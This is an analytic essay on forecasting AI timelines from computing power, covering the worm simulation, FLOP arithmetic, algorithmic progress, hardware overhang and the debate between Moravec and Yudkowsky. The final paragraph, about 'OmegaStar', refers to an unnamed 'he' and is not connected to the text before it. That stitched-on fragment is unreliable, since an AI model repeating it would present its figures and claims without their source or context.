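# Does available hardware make an AI capability achievable? Forecasting AI timelines from computing power

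## Computing power, knowledge and what "achievable" means

Compute-based forecasting predicts when an artificial intelligence (AI) capability will arrive by estimating how much computing power it needs and when somebody will have that much. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a well-known forecast of this kind in 1988. People who study AI still make them, partly because the growth of computing power is one of the few things about the future of AI that anyone can project with some confidence. But the amount of computing power a capability needs depends on what its builders know. A better method can get the same result with a small fraction of the computing power, and if nobody has a method, no amount of hardware is enough. What, then, can hardware alone show about which capabilities are achievable?

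### A worm on a single chip

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a nematode worm about a millimetre long, with 302 neurons. Biologists published a map of the connections between them in 1986, and the open-source project OpenWorm has been trying to simulate the whole animal since 2011.

Hardware is no obstacle to simulating the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (Rosen, Gaurav and Yi, 2026) describes a model of all 302 neurons on one Intel research chip. Simulations there ran at least 500 times faster than in NEURON, an established simulator for conventional computers. Ordinary consumer computers also have more than enough memory and computing power for a worm simulation, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

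Yet nobody has a program that does everything the worm does. The living animal follows chemical gradients to food, seeks out its preferred temperature, learns which smells go with harm, and sleeps. BAAIWorm, a simulation that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, models 136 of the neurons together with a body, and it crawls in a realistic zigzag toward an attractive chemical. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) classes it as a model of one behavioural regime, well short of a digital twin of the nervous system. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cited the worm as an example of missing algorithms. According to the paper, project leaders had expected success by 2014, or 2020 at the latest, but after a decade of work the simulated worms could neither crawl nor eat. Simulated worms can now crawl, but the criticism still largely applies to the rest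 of the worm's behaviour.

The modellers mostly lack information about the worm, which faster chips can't supply. Zanichelli and colleagues report that for large parts of the nervous system, researchers have only some of the electrical parameters a detailed model needs. No simulation includes neuropeptides, the signalling molecules that alter how neurons behave over seconds to hours. When Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head and watched the others respond, signals often travelled differently than the wiring diagram predicts. One could skip the biology and train a neural network on recordings of the worm's neural activity, as Simeon and colleagues did in 2024 with data from 284 worms. Their networks predicted activity for about 20 time steps. If the trend they found continued, reaching 180 steps would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

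Before asking whether a machine is fast enough for a capability, one also has to say what would count as having it. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton and colleagues (2026) connected the worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fruit fly's body and trained an artificial network to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The result walks like a fly, but they judge it biologically meaningless. It achieves the goal of a simulated body that walks convincingly, but makes no progress towards reproducing an animal's nervous system.

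### Counting operations

Computation is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations done each second. A machine that does 10^15 FLOP/s and runs for 10^7 seconds, a little under four months, does 10^22 FLOP. Because the quantities are so large and uncertain, people compare them in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, three are a factor of a thousand, and twelve are a factor of a trillion.

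Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the simplest common model of a neuron, which adds up incoming current and fires at a threshold, takes 4 to 40 FLOP per simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which also tracks the channels that let ions through the cell membrane, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. At 1,000 FLOP per millisecond, simulating the worm's 302 neurons in real time takes about 3 × 10^8 FLOP/s. Dividing each neuron into a thousand compartments to represent its branches raises the figure to 3 × 10^11, still far below the 10^13 or more that a good consumer graphics card delivers.

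But suppose the worm's behaviour depended on the motion of individual atoms in those channels. Simulations at that level usually cover a few billionths of a second or less, and Zanichelli and colleagues think it is currently unrealistic to simulate even one neuron that way for a useful length of time. They do not expect brain models to need this much detail, but they call it an open, empirical question which biological details matter. So the claim that today's hardware is fast enough for the worm depends on a belief about neuroscience, that models of roughly the Hodgkin–Huxley kind capture the details that matter.

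Compute for today's AI systems is counted in two parts. Developers first train a model by adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) on a large body of data, and then run the finished model on tasks. Training compute is the total used to produce the model, and inference compute is the amount used each time it runs. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in 2020 in *Language Models Are Few-Shot Learners*, has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total comes to roughly 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, the figure that OpenAI gave. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP. The compute used to train GPT-3 could therefore produce some 900 million such answers.

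At perfect efficiency, which no real machine reaches, the machine with 10^15 FLOP/s would take about a third of a second to write the answer with GPT-3, but ten years to train the model. Whether the machine is powerful enough for GPT-3 therefore depends on whether somebody else has already trained it.

A count of operations also leaves out how a machine is built, so two machines with the same FLOP/s may differ in what they can do. Zanichelli and colleagues find that simulations of mammalian brains are limited more by memory capacity and the speed of the links between processors than by arithmetic speed. One fast processor can also do the work of a thousand processors that are each a thousand times slower, but the reverse is not generally true, because a step may need the result of the one before it.

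### Four senses of "achievable"

Somebody who calls a capability achievable on a given machine may mean any of these:

- Possible in principle: some program would produce the capability on this machine, whether or not anybody ever writes it.
- Achievable with present knowledge: people could do it now, with the methods and data they have.
- Achievable with knowledge that people will probably gain within a stated time.
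- Affordable: a person or organisation that wants the capability can pay for it and would think it worth the money.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these meanings of "achievable" can differ. An archive wants a program that reads a difficult old handwriting. A computing centre offers its machine, which does 10^15 FLOP/s, for up to 10^7 seconds, so the project can use at most 10^22 FLOP for training. The most efficient possible method would need 10^19 FLOP, while the most efficient known method needs 10^24. Better methods reduce the known requirement by a factor of three each year, to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP after five years. Machine time costs $2,000 an hour, and the archive has $500,000.

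| Sense of "achievable" | Training compute needed | Time on the machine | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| In principle | 10^19 FLOP | 3 hours | Yes |
| With present knowledge | 10^24 FLOP | 32 years | No |
| With knowledge expected within five years | 4 × 10^21 FLOP | 48 days | Yes |
| Affordable to the archive in five years | 4 × 10^21 FLOP | 48 days, at $2.3 million | No |

The machine is the same in every row. If the stated time were three years instead of five, the third verdict would be no, because the requirement would still be almost four times what the centre offers. The archive has to wait until the seventh year, when the job costs about $250,000.

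In the example I-know-it-all figures such as 10^19 come free, because the example is made up.

In practice, nobody knows how little computing power the best possible method would need to read handwriting, let alone do a scientist's job. A claim that something is possible in principle on a certain machine is therefore usually safe, hard to check and of little use for predicting when it will happen. The usual mistake is to treat it as one of the stronger claims. "The hardware exists" sounds like a prediction about the next few years, but it may mean only that some unknown program would run on that hardware.

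### Three quantities and one condition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines a debate with Moravec in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argues that the timing of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's) depends on three factors. The first is the computing power available over time, which people can measure and which looks steady on a graph. The second is the growth of knowledge about cognition and algorithms, which is much harder to measure. The third is a function that gives the computing power needed to build AGI at any level of that knowledge. He says we know almost nothing about this function, and that ignorance of any one factor is enough to spoil the prediction.

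In symbols, a capability becomes achievable at the first date t for which

A(t) ≥ R(K(t)).

A(t) is the computing power that a builder can bring to the project at date t, not the world's total stock of chips. *Taboo “compute overhang”* points out that the relevant quantities for a forecast are how much computing power a laboratory is using and how much it could use if it wanted to.

K(t) is what people know at that date. It isn't a number, and there is no agreed scale for it. It has to include methods, and the worm example suggests it must also include data and facts about the world.

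The compute requirement, R(K), is the minimum computing power that somebody with knowledge K needs to produce the capability. If K contains no workable method, R(K) is infinite. Both sides of the condition must be in the same unit, which is total FLOP for training and FLOP/s for running a system at a useful speed. If somebody must first train a system and then run it, the condition must hold for both steps. For GPT-3 on the machine above, it holds for only one.

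As knowledge accumulates, R(K) can fall or stay the same, but it cannot rise, because people who learn a better method can still use the old one. Yudkowsky concludes that the falling requirement and the growing supply will eventually cross, so one can predict that AGI will come but not when. The crossing follows only if hardware or knowledge keeps improving far enough, since the two could approach each other and never meet. His argument about dates doesn't need this assumption, because even a perfect forecast of A(t) gives no date without a value for R(K).

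Under this condition, hardware is necessary only relative to K. Computing power of at least R(K) is necessary by definition, but R(K) changes with K. In the archive's case, "this needs 10^24 FLOP" is true today and false next year, although the handwriting is the same. To show that a task needs a certain amount of computing power whatever anybody discovers, one would have to prove that no possible method needs less. Computer scientists have such proofs for a few precisely defined problems. For example, any program that sorts n items by comparing them in pairs needs on the order of n log n comparisons in the worst case. Nobody has a useful proof of this kind for driving a car or running a company.

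A large A(t) is also not sufficient by itself, because R(K(t)) may be larger still, or infinite. A well-equipped team's failure is some evidence that the task requires more computing power than the team has, given present knowledge, but it is very weak evidence that the machine could not do the task with a better program.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a fixed result. It can also be described as the gain in a model's capability over time with a fixed amount of training compute, as in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Cheaper hardware is separate from algorithmic progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes the number of operations a dollar buys from the performance each operation yields, and illustrates gains in performance per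 operation with a rate of about three times a year. At that rate, a training run that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later.

Researchers measure a single improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines this gain as a function f(C). If the old method reaches some performance with compute C, the new method reaches the same performance with C/f(C). The gain may depend on C. Suppose, to invent figures again, that a new design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 20 at 10^24 FLOP. A laboratory that trains larger models each year will then measure a growing gain from the same design, and may mistake this for a series of new improvements.

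*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that methods improve overall by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Compounded over five years, the low figure gives a factor of 243 and the high one a factor of nearly 800 million. In the archive's case, improvement by a factor of 60 a year would bring the program within its budget after two years instead of seven. A forecaster who knows the hardware to within a few per cent may still be years out, because the uncertainty in this rate far outweighs all the others.

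Effective compute combines the two kinds of progress in one number by multiplying physical compute by the gain from better methods since a reference date. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, using methods ten times as efficient as those of the reference year, counts as 10^25. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4, better methods contributed a gain of perhaps 5 to 50 times, and effective training compute grew by a factor of between 10^5 and 10^6. Dividing the total growth by the gain from methods leaves about 20,000 times for physical compute, so most of the growth came from hardware and spending. The paper puts yearly growth in effective compute at more than 10 times from initial training alone, while Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses about 15 times for AI progress as a whole.

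Effective compute moves the gain from the right-hand side of the condition above to the left. Let G(t) be the gain since a reference date t₀. Then A(t) × G(t) ≥ R(K(t₀)) is equivalent to A(t) ≥ R(K(t)), provided that G is the same at every scale and that the old methods would have worked with enough computing power. If the knowledge available at t₀ contained no route to the capability, R(K(t₀)) is infinite and no amount of effective compute is enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns that, because hardware and methods complement each other, one cannot extrapolate performance over many orders of magnitude from growth in only one of them.

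### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is a state in which the hardware for a capability already exists and only the software is missing. With K′ for some body of knowledge that people do not yet have,

R(K′) ≤ A(t) < R(K(t)).

The available computing power is not enough to achieve the capability with present knowledge, but it would be with K′. Once builders have K′, they can achieve the capability immediately, without more chips.

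Sources use "overhang" in different ways. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term for a situation in which, by the time somebody develops the software for powerful AI, enough hardware exists to run many copies, so that a great many systems exist soon after the first. The gap between training and inference compute makes this likely for systems like GPT-3. A cluster that trained GPT-3 in 10^7 seconds would afterwards have enough computing power to run roughly 9,000 copies, each writing ten tokens a second. In the opposite case, the software comes before the hardware is cheap, and the first powerful system is expensive and stays rare for a while. LessWrong's *computing overhang* emphasizes new algorithms that use existing machines far better than the old ones did. *Measuring hardware overhang* uses a similar concept and tests it on chess programs and old computers. *Taboo "compute overhang"*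 offers, as the best candidate for a standard definition, a situation in which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, which has more to do with money and willingness than with missing software. However, it recommends avoiding the term or defining it at every use.

It also raises an objection to the concept of an overhang. With arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would be enough for human-level AI, so saying that sufficient hardware exists is almost uninformative. The objection is sound if K′ is unspecified. In the archive's case, the centre's offer is 1,000 times the requirement if K′ is the best method that could ever exist, and about 2.4 times if K′ is what people will know in five years. Both are overhangs, but only the smaller one matters for planning. A commenter on the same post defends the concept by narrowing it to insights that researchers have a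 realistic chance of finding soon. This answers the objection, but applying the narrower concept requires a judgement about future discoveries that can't be derived from the amount of hardware available.

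## From brain-scale hardware to human-level AI: the argument and its premises

Everybody agrees that the human brain has human-level intelligence. If somebody could count the operations it performs each second, the count might serve as an estimate of the compute requirement, and the falling price of computers would then supply a date. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, attribute versions of this argument to Moravec, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff and the novelist Vernor Vinge. They set it out in two premises and a conclusion:

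1. Hardware will go on improving exponentially, and within several decades processing power greater than the human brain's will be inexpensive.
2. If that much processing power were inexpensive, people would probably develop the software for broadly human-level AI within two decades.
3. So there will probably be human-level AI before 2060.

In the notation of the previous section, the hardware premise is that A(t) will exceed the brain's rate of operation at a low price. The software premise is that R(K(t)) will fall to that rate within about twenty years. Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) uses different numbers, allowing 30 years for the software after cheap hardware arrives in about 2040. A forecaster can support the hardware date with decades of computer prices, but nobody has a comparable record for estimating whether the software will take 20 years, 30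 or 200.

### Scaling up the retina

Moravec came to the question through robot vision. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the early 1970s his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereoscopic vision in real time. He first estimated the whole brain's computing power at about 10^12 operations per second by counting its switching operations. He wanted a more careful figure for his book *Mind Children* (1988), so he turned to the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists knew what the retina computes, and programmers had written vision software that does similar work.

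Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, gives the steps:

1. A million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each carries a signal about edges or motion in one small patch of the image. One image therefore takes a million detections.
2. The retina handles about ten images a second, or 10^7 detections.
3. A robot vision program uses about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions a second.
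4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10^14 instructions a second.

In 1988 he had estimated 10^13, because he scaled by neuron count instead of volume. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The earlier result is also hard to reproduce, since the 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, which would give 10^12.

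Moravec thought that chess supported his figure of 10^14 instructions a second. A general-purpose computer would need about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second to examine positions as fast as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. That is about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction. If Kasparov could apply only a three-hundredth, the same match would support a figure of 10^15.

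Moravec calls the last step "a risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. He also accepted, in the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), that the retina could be unrepresentative in either direction. Evolution may have packed more computation into it than into ordinary brain tissue, because vision is important and the retina has to be thin, or the need for transparency may have ruled out better designs.

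Other people counted signals between neurons and got larger numbers. In the same commentary, Sandberg grouped the neurons of the cortex into 10^8 columns with 10^14 links between them, each carrying 100 spikes a second. At one instruction per spike, that is 10^16 instructions a second. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that a brain needs 2 × 10^16 operations a second, and expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed in 2023. Moravec replied to Sandberg that such counts are not very useful, since two circuits can reach the same result with very different numbers of spikes.

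Carlsmith (2020) gives the most thorough estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain*. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates how many FLOP/s a model of the brain's mechanisms would need to perform the brain's tasks. As a rough illustration, suppose the brain has 10^14 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another, and each passes on one spike a second. A model that uses one FLOP per spike needs 10^14 FLOP/s, and a model that uses a hundred needs 10^16. Carlsmith finds the range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible.

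He gives less weight to Moravec's approach of scaling up from a part of the brain, partly because the retina may differ too much from the rest. His third method sets an upper limit using the brain's energy budget and the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. He only briefly discusses the fourth, which is based on how much information moves around the brain. Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and sees a less than 10% chance that a machine needs more than 10^21. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

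All of these figures depend on knowledge, although they can look like plain facts about the brain. Moravec's 10^14 is about 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he says is probably too few to simulate a neuron. He had in mind very efficient programs that imitate what a thousand neurons achieve together. Programmers could write such programs for detecting edges and motion, but not for the rest of the brain. So 10^14 is an estimate of R(K) for a K in which people understand the whole brain as well as they understood the retina.

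The estimate of the brain's processing power also depends on the task. Moravec rates a person's ability at general-purpose calculation at under one instruction a second. The estimate rises to 10^14 instructions a second if the task is for a computer to imitate the person.

### The hardware arrived

*Mind Children* projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. The supercomputer projection was accurate. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* gives 2008 as the year supercomputers reached that speed, but Moravec reports that several had passed it by the early 2000s. In 2004, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that exceeded that speed and cost about $6 million.

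Cheap hardware also came early. By 2020, Carlsmith notes, Nvidia's V100 chip offered about 10^14 FLOP/s for about $10,000, or 10^13 per $1,000. A chip built for bulk arithmetic is less flexible than the general-purpose machine Moravec had in mind, so this comparison makes the chip look somewhat better than it is. Kurzweil's larger figure, 2 × 10^16 operations a second, still cost about $2 million at the V100's price, three years before he expected it to cost $1,000.

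Human-level AI did not follow when supercomputers reached Moravec's figure. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an imaginary Moravec predicts strong AI for around 2010, but the real Moravec tied his forecast to cheap machines. He saw no reason to use a $20 million computer to produce one artificial person when millions of real ones were available at much lower cost. In *The Universal Robot*, he expected robots that reason like humans between 2030 and 2040. The absence of human-level AI around 2010 therefore counts against the idea that AI appears as soon as some machine matches the brain, but not against Moravec's own date.

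An earlier forecast by Moravec failed. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he estimated that the computers used in AI research were about a million times too slow. He expected the cost of computing to fall by a factor of 1,000 in ten years, which would make human equivalence achievable for a million dollars. According to his later account, computing that cost a million dollars in the 1970s still cost tens of thousands in the mid-1980s, so the cost fell by a factor of 100 at most.

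The hardware premise can nevertheless tolerate large errors in estimates of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith's plausible range covers a factor of 10,000. If the price of computing halves every year, as Moravec believed it did in the late 1990s, crossing that range takes 13 years. If it halves every two years, crossing it takes 27. A hundredfold error in the estimate therefore shifts the date by roughly a decade. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) gives a 30% chance that computers could already match the brain's operations at a similar cost, a 45% chance that this would happen between then and 2040, and a 25% chance that it would happen later.

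### Why cheap hardware might bring the software

Moravec and Kurzweil both knew that a fast computer is useless without a program. Supporting the software premise requires a reason why faster hardware would make programs easier to write.

One reason is that faster machines let researchers run experiments more quickly. In the 1970s Moravec was writing a program to steer a vehicle by camera. The program took several minutes to process each image, and he often needed tens of images to see whether a change had helped, so one test took hours. Many of his ideas for improving the program would have made it another 10 or 100 times slower. Testing them would have taken days or weeks, so he couldn't reasonably try them.

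Computing power can also take the place of insight. Moravec compared AI with flight, where even a shingle will fly with enough power, and engineers refine their aerodynamics after they have some bad aeroplanes to learn from. His later example of machine reading is more convincing. In the late 1980s, when ordinary computers did about ten million instructions a second, programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once computers were ten times as fast, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples. Carlsmith makes the point more generally, saying that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write.

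Finally, cheap computers attract a growing number of clever people to computer science, which Sandberg counts among the ways hardware helps AI.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser, doubted this line of thought. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) wrote that current ideas might fail to produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and that existing computers might achieve it if people programmed them well enough. He allowed that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase. Moravec, in *Ripples and Puddles*, grants that existing hardware might seem sufficient for reasoning, but calls the idea preposterous for sight and hearing, where megabytes of raw data arrive every second.

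McCarthy also proposed a test of Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and lacked only a fast enough machine. By Moravec's own figures, processing one picture by brute force would take about 160,000 seconds (a little under two days) on the laboratory's computer, or about nine hours on the newer model. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy suggested that if speed was all Moravec lacked, he could run the program overnight on one picture and show everybody that it worked.

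This is a strong answer to the claim about known solutions. A slow machine can run any program that a fast one can, given enough memory and time. But patience doesn't help much with finding the program. If that takes ten thousand trials and each trial takes a night, the search takes 27 years.

Moravec's main historical evidence was a long pause in the growth of computing power available to AI programs. Between 1960 and 1990, he writes in the 1998 paper, computers became 100,000 times as powerful, but the typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second. Funding had shrunk, the number of research groups had grown, and many researchers thought their machines ought to be fast enough. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country. He concluded that computing power was "the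 pacing factor for AI".

Hanson, an economist, found a weakness in this evidence. Progress had followed hardware in chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting, but many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought slow computers limited progress there. They worked instead on problems where they believed their programs lacked knowledge, and there is no particular reason to expect progress on those problems to follow hardware. Moravec answered that these researchers had made a giant mistake, because most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. That may be right, but it makes knowledge a separate requirement that cheap processors don't meet.

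Hanson also asked whether, on Moravec's view, the field should dismiss most of its researchers and buy faster computers for the rest. Moravec answered with a simple model in which a thousand researchers each have a computer that costs as much as they do, the price of computing halves every year, and AI needs 10^14 instructions a second. They succeed in year 20. If the field keeps only 500 researchers and spends the savings on hardware, the computers are fast enough in year 19; with 125 researchers, in year 17; and with ten, in year 14. Moravec didn't believe the last result, because he thought ten people could never get through enough trial and error. Hanson replied that the model still lacked a rule for how many successful trials a given number of researchers and machines produce. The software premise is in effect a guess at that rule.

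By 2010 Sandberg had become sceptical of a strong link between hardware and AI progress. He wrote that better hardware had clearly helped with chess, vision, text processing and the use of large datasets, but that better software often brought bigger jumps. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He suspected a bottleneck that more money can't remove, because each experiment depends on the results of the last, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't do what 1,000 people do in ten. His evidence predates the large trained models. Most of the growth in effective compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4 came from hardware and spending, as one would expect if computing power can produce a good deal of software. That growth doesn't show how much more software another thousandfold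 increase in computing power would produce.

If better hardware didn't help at all with developing the software, the argument couldn't predict when human-level AI would arrive. It would arrive once both the hardware and the software were ready. A forecaster who was certain when the hardware would be available would know only that AI couldn't run cheaply before then with the methods assumed in the brain estimate. They could still expect the software in 2050 or 2300 without contradicting the hardware premise.

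### Running a mind and producing one

Moravec's 10^13 or 10^14 operations a second is the computing power needed to run a mind that somebody has already programmed. It excludes training, which for GPT-3 took far more computation than producing an answer. Carlsmith notes that ResNet-152, an image classifier, took a billion times as much computation to train as it needs for one image. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, trained on about five million games against itself. With enough memory and perfect efficiency, a 2004 supercomputer that did 10^13 operations a second could have run GPT-3 faster than people talk, but would have needed about a thousand years to train it.

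In 1988 few people had reason to consider the computing power needed to train an AI separately from the power needed to run it. Programmers wrote most AI software by hand, which took years of human work but very little machine time. The programs that read text at the end of the 1980s learned very little from examples. The brain also gave people no reason to think that learning required a larger machine, since a child learns with the same organ that it uses for everything else, at the same number of operations a second. One might well conclude that a computer as fast as a brain could learn like a child if somebody knew how to set it up.

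By 1998 Moravec had distinguished the computing power needed to train a robot from the power needed to run it. He imagined factories where supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own processor, would learn from large training sets and copy the results into many robots. He still based his dates on the robot's processor and left out the training computer. On his assumptions this omission was harmless, because once a robot's brain costs $1,000, a machine 1,000 times as powerful costs around $1 million, which a factory can afford.

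Whether 1,000 times is enough depends on how much computation the machine would need to learn what a person knows. At 10^17 operations a second, it would do about 3 × 10^24 in a year. A brain that does 10^15 a second performs about 10^24 in its first 30 years, so a year would be ample if the machine could learn as efficiently as a person. But a newborn's brain is already the product of evolution. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* cites an estimate of more than 10^40 operations for all the brains that evolution went through on the way to humans. If the machine had to do that many, it would need more than a million billion years.

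It is unclear how much of evolution's work a builder would have to repeat. Moravec points out that the human genome holds only a few billion bits, too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons individually, so the brain must start from a fairly regular plan and learn the rest. But even a short plan can be very hard to find. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, built a forecast around this range of training compute.

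### The 20-watt objection

Yudkowsky thinks that counting the computation needed to produce an AI doesn't fix the argument, because comparisons with biology are the wrong way to predict when AI will arrive. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, he writes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, and nobody concludes that AGI will come when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. He argues that if we could predict AGI's arrival from the brain's use of computation, we should also be able to predict it from the brain's use of energy.

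People reject the energy version at once because they know that neurons use power to pump ions across membranes and chips use it to switch transistors. Nobody knows in similar detail how brains use computation, or how the first AGI will. Yudkowsky thinks the computation comparison seems reasonable only because of this ignorance, and that anyone who learned the details would find it just as futile.

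The two differ, though, because a general-purpose computer can carry out the steps of any other computing process, if more slowly, once somebody writes the program. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, a computer with that much speed to spare and enough memory could do the same work in the brain's own way. The brain's operation count can therefore put a rough ceiling on the computation needed to run a mind, for builders who know enough. Its 20 watts can't be used to set a similar limit for existing chips, since no program can make a chip use energy as a neuron does. Carlsmith claims little more than a rough ceiling for his own numbers. But such a ceiling doesn't show when anybody will have the necessary knowledge, so the objection succeeds against Moravec's dates.

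Yudkowsky is also confident that sufficiently skilled builders could use much less computing power than the upper limit. Most neurons fire fewer than 200 times a second, and by a rule of thumb in neuroscience, anything the brain does at the speed of perception takes at most about 100 sequential steps. A chip can do a billion sequential steps a second, so it can use methods that no brain could. Exact arithmetic also takes far more synapses than transistors, because synapses are noisy and transistors are exact. He adds that evolution's early designs are poor. By his figures, the brain spends about half a million times as much energy on computing as thermodynamics requires, even though evolution has had much longer to refine neurons than general intelligence.

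Some of these arguments are stronger than others. A cell that wastes energy by pumping too many ions isn't necessarily wasting computation, and may still be part of an excellent algorithm. Faster serial processing should help more with a long chain of reasoning than with vision, where a million patches of an image need the same treatment at once. On the other side, Moravec noted in 1976 that the few nervous systems biologists had traced, such as parts of the sea slug's and the locust's, turned out to be efficient and clever, as one would expect when every spare neuron needs food. But he agreed with Yudkowsky about newer abilities. *The Universal Robot* estimates that rational thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and describes the parts of the brain devoted to it as poorly organised. It seems likely, then, that a machine could reason with fewer operations than a brain uses, though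 neither Moravec nor Yudkowsky can say how many fewer.

The best reply on Moravec's behalf comes from Yudkowsky's own essay, which suggests that human engineers are surely not that incompetent compared with biology, so they should need at most one or two orders of magnitude of extra computing power. Moravec himself held a similar view. He argued in 1976 that if evolution has produced something, designing an equally good version can't be impossibly difficult, and that octopuses, birds and mammals had developed their intelligence separately. In his replies to Hanson, he estimated that evolution took at most 10^18 survival experiments, including failures, to produce natural intelligence.

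Aircraft are a favourable precedent for him, since they far surpassed birds within a few decades. Yudkowsky offers spiders as an unfavourable one. If engineers needed only a little more computing power than biology uses, supercomputers ought to match a spider's agility and vision better than they do. The worm in the previous section poses a similar problem, because hardware is plentiful but nobody has reproduced the worm's full behaviour. Neither example is decisive, because nobody has spent as much on artificial spiders as on aircraft, and copying a particular animal is harder than building something equally capable.

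The number of trials is a bigger problem for the reply. A laboratory that ran a million experiments a day would need nearly three billion years to run 10^18. Engineers can beat evolution only if insight lets them skip almost all of those trials, and the software premise was supposed to establish how quickly people gain insight. The argument still supports a weaker conclusion, that once hardware well above the brain's is cheap, the cost of running a mind is probably not what prevents AI. The cost of producing one may still prevent it, and so may not knowing how.

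### When the software comes late

Without relying on any particular date, Shulman and Sandberg concluded that the longer the software takes, the larger the hardware overhang will be when it is ready. Sandberg explains that if hardware is the obstacle instead, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest machine its builders can afford, leaving them little computing power for further copies.

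Suppose a million dollars buys just enough computing power to run one human-level AI in 2040, and the price of computing halves every two years. If the software arrives in 2040, the million dollars buys one AI. If it arrives in 2060, the same money buys about 1,000, and if it arrives in 2080, about a million. Owners could also run fewer AIs at higher speeds, and Salamon (2011) expects that AI delayed by software might think much faster than humans from the start. Sandberg concludes that pessimists about software should expect AI to arrive late and change things very suddenly. He finds it hard to argue coherently for a late and gradual arrival.

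The early case is less gradual than he supposed. He assumed that the first AI would take up nearly all of its builders' hardware, which is true if running it is the main expense. If training is the main expense, the training cluster can run many copies at once, like the 9,000 of GPT-3 in the previous section, even without a delay in the software. This is one reason Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* predicts that automated AI researchers will outnumber the leading human ones by orders of magnitude soon after they become possible. A delay would increase the number of copies. If GPT-3's method had come ten years later, and the price of computing had halved every two years, a cluster of the same price could have run nearly 300,000 copies.

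OmegaStar is AlphaStar made ten million times larger, or about the size of a human brain. The original AlphaStar has about a tenth as many parameters as a honeybee has synapses. He estimates that a model of OmegaStar's size would need at most 10^30 FLOP to match AlphaStar at StarCraft. Training it as much on each of the 30,000 games in the online store Steam would take about 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which he rounds down to 10^34. The builders could use the remaining compute to train it to predict text, images and video.

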